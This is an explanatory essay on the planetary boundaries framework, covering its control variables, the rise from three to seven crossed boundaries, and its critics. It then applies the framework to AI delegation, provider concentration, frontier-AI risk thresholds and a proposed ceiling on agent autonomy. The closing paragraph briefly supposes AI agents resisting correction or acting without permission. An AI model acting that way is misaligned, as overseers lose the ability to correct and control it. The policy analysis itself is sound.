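The reference state is the Holocene, the relatively stable period of more than 10,000 years since the last ice age, when people developed farming and complex societies.

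For climate change, the main control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialization. Geological evidence suggests that the planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to 450 ppm, give or take 100. A rise to between 350 and 550 ppm might therefore eventually melt some of the large polar ice sheets. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 350 ppm, but the concentration in 2009 was already 387 ppm.

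A 2015 update lowered the upper end of the zone to 450 ppm. By 2026 the concentration had reached 426 ppm, as Thompson (2026) reports in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*. That is 76% of the way through the current zone, but would be only 38% of the way through the original one.

People set a planetary boundary at what they consider a safe distance from danger, whereas a tipping point is a property of the planet. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, compared crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

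A policy target also takes account of what governments think they can achieve. Support for limiting warming to 2°C rested partly on forecasts of damage and partly on what seemed realistic given the warming that past emissions had already made unavoidable. Rockström and colleagues left feasibility out, but they acknowledged that the position of a boundary depends on how much risk people are willing to take, so setting one also involves a value judgement.

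### From three crossed boundaries to seven

Rockström and colleagues estimated in 2009 that people had crossed three boundaries, those for climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023), in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, proposed boundaries for all nine processes for the first time and found six crossed. They also renamed the zone of uncertainty the "zone of increasing risk". The table shows some of the values. Rockström, Donges and colleagues (2024) compare them with earlier versions in *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth*.

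| Control variable | Pre-industrial value | Boundary | Upper end of zone | Value in 2023 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 280 | 350 | 450 | 417 |
| Extra energy trapped by human activity (watts per square metre) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.91 |
| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater (lower values make it harder to build shells) | 3.44 | 2.75 | 2.41 | 2.8 |
| Share of original forest remaining | 100% | 75% | 54% | 60% |
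| Extinctions per million species per year | 1 | 10 | 100 | over 100 |
| Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing | 0% | 0% | not set | above zero |

Ocean acidification became the seventh planetary boundary to be crossed in 2025. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) reported that tiny sea snails, an important food for many species, showed signs of shell damage. The Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute, again found seven of the nine boundaries crossed, and Thompson reports that all seven were at their worst recorded values. Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* that four were in the high-risk zone: climate change, the condition of the living world, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and synthetic chemicals and other "novel entities".

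The number of crossed boundaries rose from three to six partly because scientists changed what they measured. In 2009 crops covered 11.7% of ice-free land, below the boundary of 15%. In 2015 scientists measured forests instead and found 62% of the original area left, below the required 75%, so land use went from safe to crossed. Fresh water crossed its boundary in 2023, when scientists stopped measuring the volume people used and began measuring the share of land where water had moved outside its pre-industrial range. Synthetic chemicals had no boundary value before 2023. These three changes account for the whole rise. Even so, the 2024 review concluded that every process except ozone depletion had worsened over time.

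### Limits without a known cliff

Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, review a decade of criticism. There is little evidence of a global threshold for several of the framework's nine processes, including land use, freshwater use and biodiversity loss. Fertiliser can abruptly turn a clear lake murky, but this is a local threshold rather than a global one. Some critics therefore call the boundary values arbitrary. Montoya and colleagues went further, writing that the idea of planetary boundaries adds no insight into threats to biodiversity and promotes "pernicious policies".

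Defenders reply that such critics confuse boundaries with tipping points. Forests and soils store carbon and regulate water, so their slow decline can make a threshold in the climate easier to cross, and many local collapses can add up to a global problem. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it does not explain why the limit on cropland should be 15% rather than 18%, because without a tipping point for cropland, each extra percentage point may only do somewhat more harm. A limit may also be treated as an allowance. In 2009, the journal *Nature* raised the concern that policymakers might use the boundaries to justify damage up to the point of no return.

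The choice of the Holocene as the desirable state of the planet can also be criticised as a value judgement, since a farmer in a cold region might prefer a warmer climate. In its defence, no other state is known to have supported farming and cities, and the framework does not require an exact return to the past. Its boundary of 350 ppm of carbon dioxide is well above the pre-industrial 280. This defence is strong for the climate, because the alternative is to test unfamiliar conditions on eight billion people.

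### Who bears the harm and who decides

A global limit can obscure who would have to act to meet it. If the world must keep 75% of its forests, the burden could fall on countries that still have them, while much of Europe cleared its own for farmland centuries ago. A global figure can also hide local harm. *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026) notes that the world as a whole is within the boundary for aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, but that some regions may have unsafe levels.

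The original framework did not try to divide burdens fairly, and later work has tried to repair this. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023) estimated two limits for each process, one that keeps the planet stable and one that keeps people from significant harm, and adopted the stricter:

limit = min(safe limit, just limit)

For climate change, the safe limit is 1.5°C of warming, but the just limit is 1°C because many people suffer serious harm before the planet as a whole becomes unstable. People had already exceeded seven of the eight limits the study set globally. In *A just world on a safe planet*, Gupta, Bai and colleagues (2024) added a floor, the minimum access to natural resources that people need for a dignified life and to escape poverty. They call the space between this floor and the limits a safe and just corridor. These limits protect vulnerable people better than the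 original ones, but a limit of 1°C still does not determine which country has to cut its emissions.

The last criticism is about who has the authority to set the limits. The 29 scientists behind the 2009 proposal were almost all natural scientists, and they did not systematically consult governments or the public. When a city sets a target for river pollution, politicians weigh clean water against other needs. If experts present the same number as a natural boundary, politicians can only comply with it. Utrecht University's *Critical review of the planetary-boundary approach* describes Biermann and Kim as warning of a world in which the limits are "decided by experts and professors, not by the people".

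Pickering and Persson (Persson helped write the 2009 paper) answer that experts and citizens can work out boundaries through repeated dialogue and then negotiate separate "planetary targets". That division of labour is sensible if scientists publish how risk rises with the control variable and let elected governments choose how much risk to accept. Biermann and Kim doubt that anyone has yet shown it can work.

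### Three control variables for delegation

Most work that connects AI with planetary boundaries concerns the electricity and water that data centres use, and so the pressure they put on the existing nine boundaries. But a hospital could become unable to work without AI even if the data centre running it used only clean power. None of the works discussed here proposes a boundary for delegation, but one can try the method on three possible control variables.

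**Consequential decisions without human review.** Nobody knows of a share at which a society as a whole loses control, but a single workplace may have a threshold that is possible to estimate. Suppose N nurses assess M patients a month, and each nurse has to judge k patients unaided to stay in practice. The largest share of cases the hospital can leave entirely to software is

1 − kN/M

With 60 nurses and 6,000 patients, the answer is 80% if k is 20 and 60% if k is 40. If researchers knew only that k lay somewhere between these values, the zone of uncertainty would run from 60% to 80%, and the boundary would be 60%. Choosing 60% over 80% means that nurses judge another 1,200 patients a month, which takes 100 hours at five minutes each. Where people can't keep up with the software, choosing the cautious end of the zone would mean giving up some of the software's benefits altogether.

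A national average would be a poor control variable for delegation, as a global total is for fresh water, because it hides local differences. If half the hospitals delegated 20% of cases and the other half delegated all of them, the average would be 60%, but nurses in those other hospitals would get no practice.

A reference state is harder to choose for delegation than for the planet, where scientists use the Holocene. Banks used automatic credit scores long before chatbots, and officials working alone made many bad decisions that nobody reviewed, so there is no particular reason to think the share delegated in 2021 was safe. Synthetic chemicals posed a similar problem because they did not exist in the Holocene, so scientists set the boundary at zero releases of chemicals that had not been adequately tested for safety. The equivalent for AI would be to delegate no consequential decisions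 to untested systems. This rule needs no historical baseline, but testing one product would not show what happens when every hospital in the country adopts it.

Medical and financial regulators could set limits in their own fields. A legislature would first have to define "consequential", since a refused loan may be trivial to one applicant and ruinous to another.

**Critical functions that can run without AI.** As with forest cover, a higher value is safer. This variable has no known threshold, and the share alone can overstate safety because functions depend on one another. Suppose a hospital needs five outside services, such as power, water and deliveries, and 90% of the country's services can run without AI. If the other 10% are spread at random, the chance that all five can run without AI is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A planner should therefore worry more about which functions lack a fallback than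 about how many do.

The reference state is clearer for delegation to AI. Every critical function that existed in 1990 ran without modern AI, though perhaps more slowly and for fewer people. Functions created since then may never have run without it. A government is well placed to set the limit because it already has to decide which services must continue in an emergency, and it can test whether they run without AI by switching the software off.

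**Concentration among providers.** A limit on concentration can be based on the capacity to cope when one provider fails. If a country has 200 hospitals that all depend on AI, and enough reserve staff to keep 30 of them running without it, no provider should serve more than 15% of them. That requires at least seven providers, which count as separate only if they do not share an underlying model. If one provider served 40% of the hospitals, its failure could leave 80 needing help at once.

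If every hospital could manage without AI, however, this reason for limiting concentration would largely disappear. The limits depend on one another, as in the original framework, where each boundary assumes that people have not crossed any of the others. Looking for a historical reference state is of little use, because there was no safe market in AI triage to return to. Competition authorities could restrict concentration within a country, but a small country has little influence over the world market and might do better to require its hospitals to use different suppliers.

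### Thresholds for risk and ceilings on autonomy

Existing proposals for AI limits mostly concern individual models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on training compute, model capabilities and risk. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act uses it as a first filter and places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model's capabilities are a better guide. A *risk threshold* directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance by requiring that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set amount.

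Other industries already use risk thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The range between them resembles a zone of increasing risk. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk. Giving regulators that role would avoid part of the objection to expert-set planetary boundaries.

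In 2024, 16 companies meeting in Seoul promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Companies were increasingly defining such thresholds by a model's capabilities, but Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether these thresholds kept risk acceptable. A company can also promise to set a threshold without saying what it will do when a model reaches it. Microsoft's documents, for instance, do not rule out deploying a model in the "critical" risk class.

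*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting the autonomy of AI agents directly. It divides an agent's agency into three properties: how rigidly it keeps its preferences, how far it operates without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Boddy and Joseph propose training simple detectors on a model's internal activity to measure each property, then altering that activity to turn the property up or down. Regulators could set lower limits for sensitive fields and a hard ceiling for all agents, which the paper compares to emission standards.

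The proposal gives no value for the ceiling, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach still needs testing across fields and types of agent. Nobody can yet draw a zone of uncertainty for the ceiling, because that would require knowing how the risk changes with the measured level of agency.

A ceiling on the share of decisions that AI agents make without human review would not limit the total number of such decisions. Emission standards for cars have the same gap, because they limit the exhaust from each kilometre, but total exhaust also depends on how far people drive. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day, 20% of them without human review, for a total of 20,000 unreviewed decisions. If a ceiling halves that share while the number of agents quadruples, the total doubles to 40,000.

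A ceiling on autonomy could still make an agent less likely to resist correction or act without permission, but it would do little to limit dependence. Triage software that only displays recommendations has almost no autonomy, so it would stay under the strictest ceiling even if a hospital's nurses could no longer triage patients without it.
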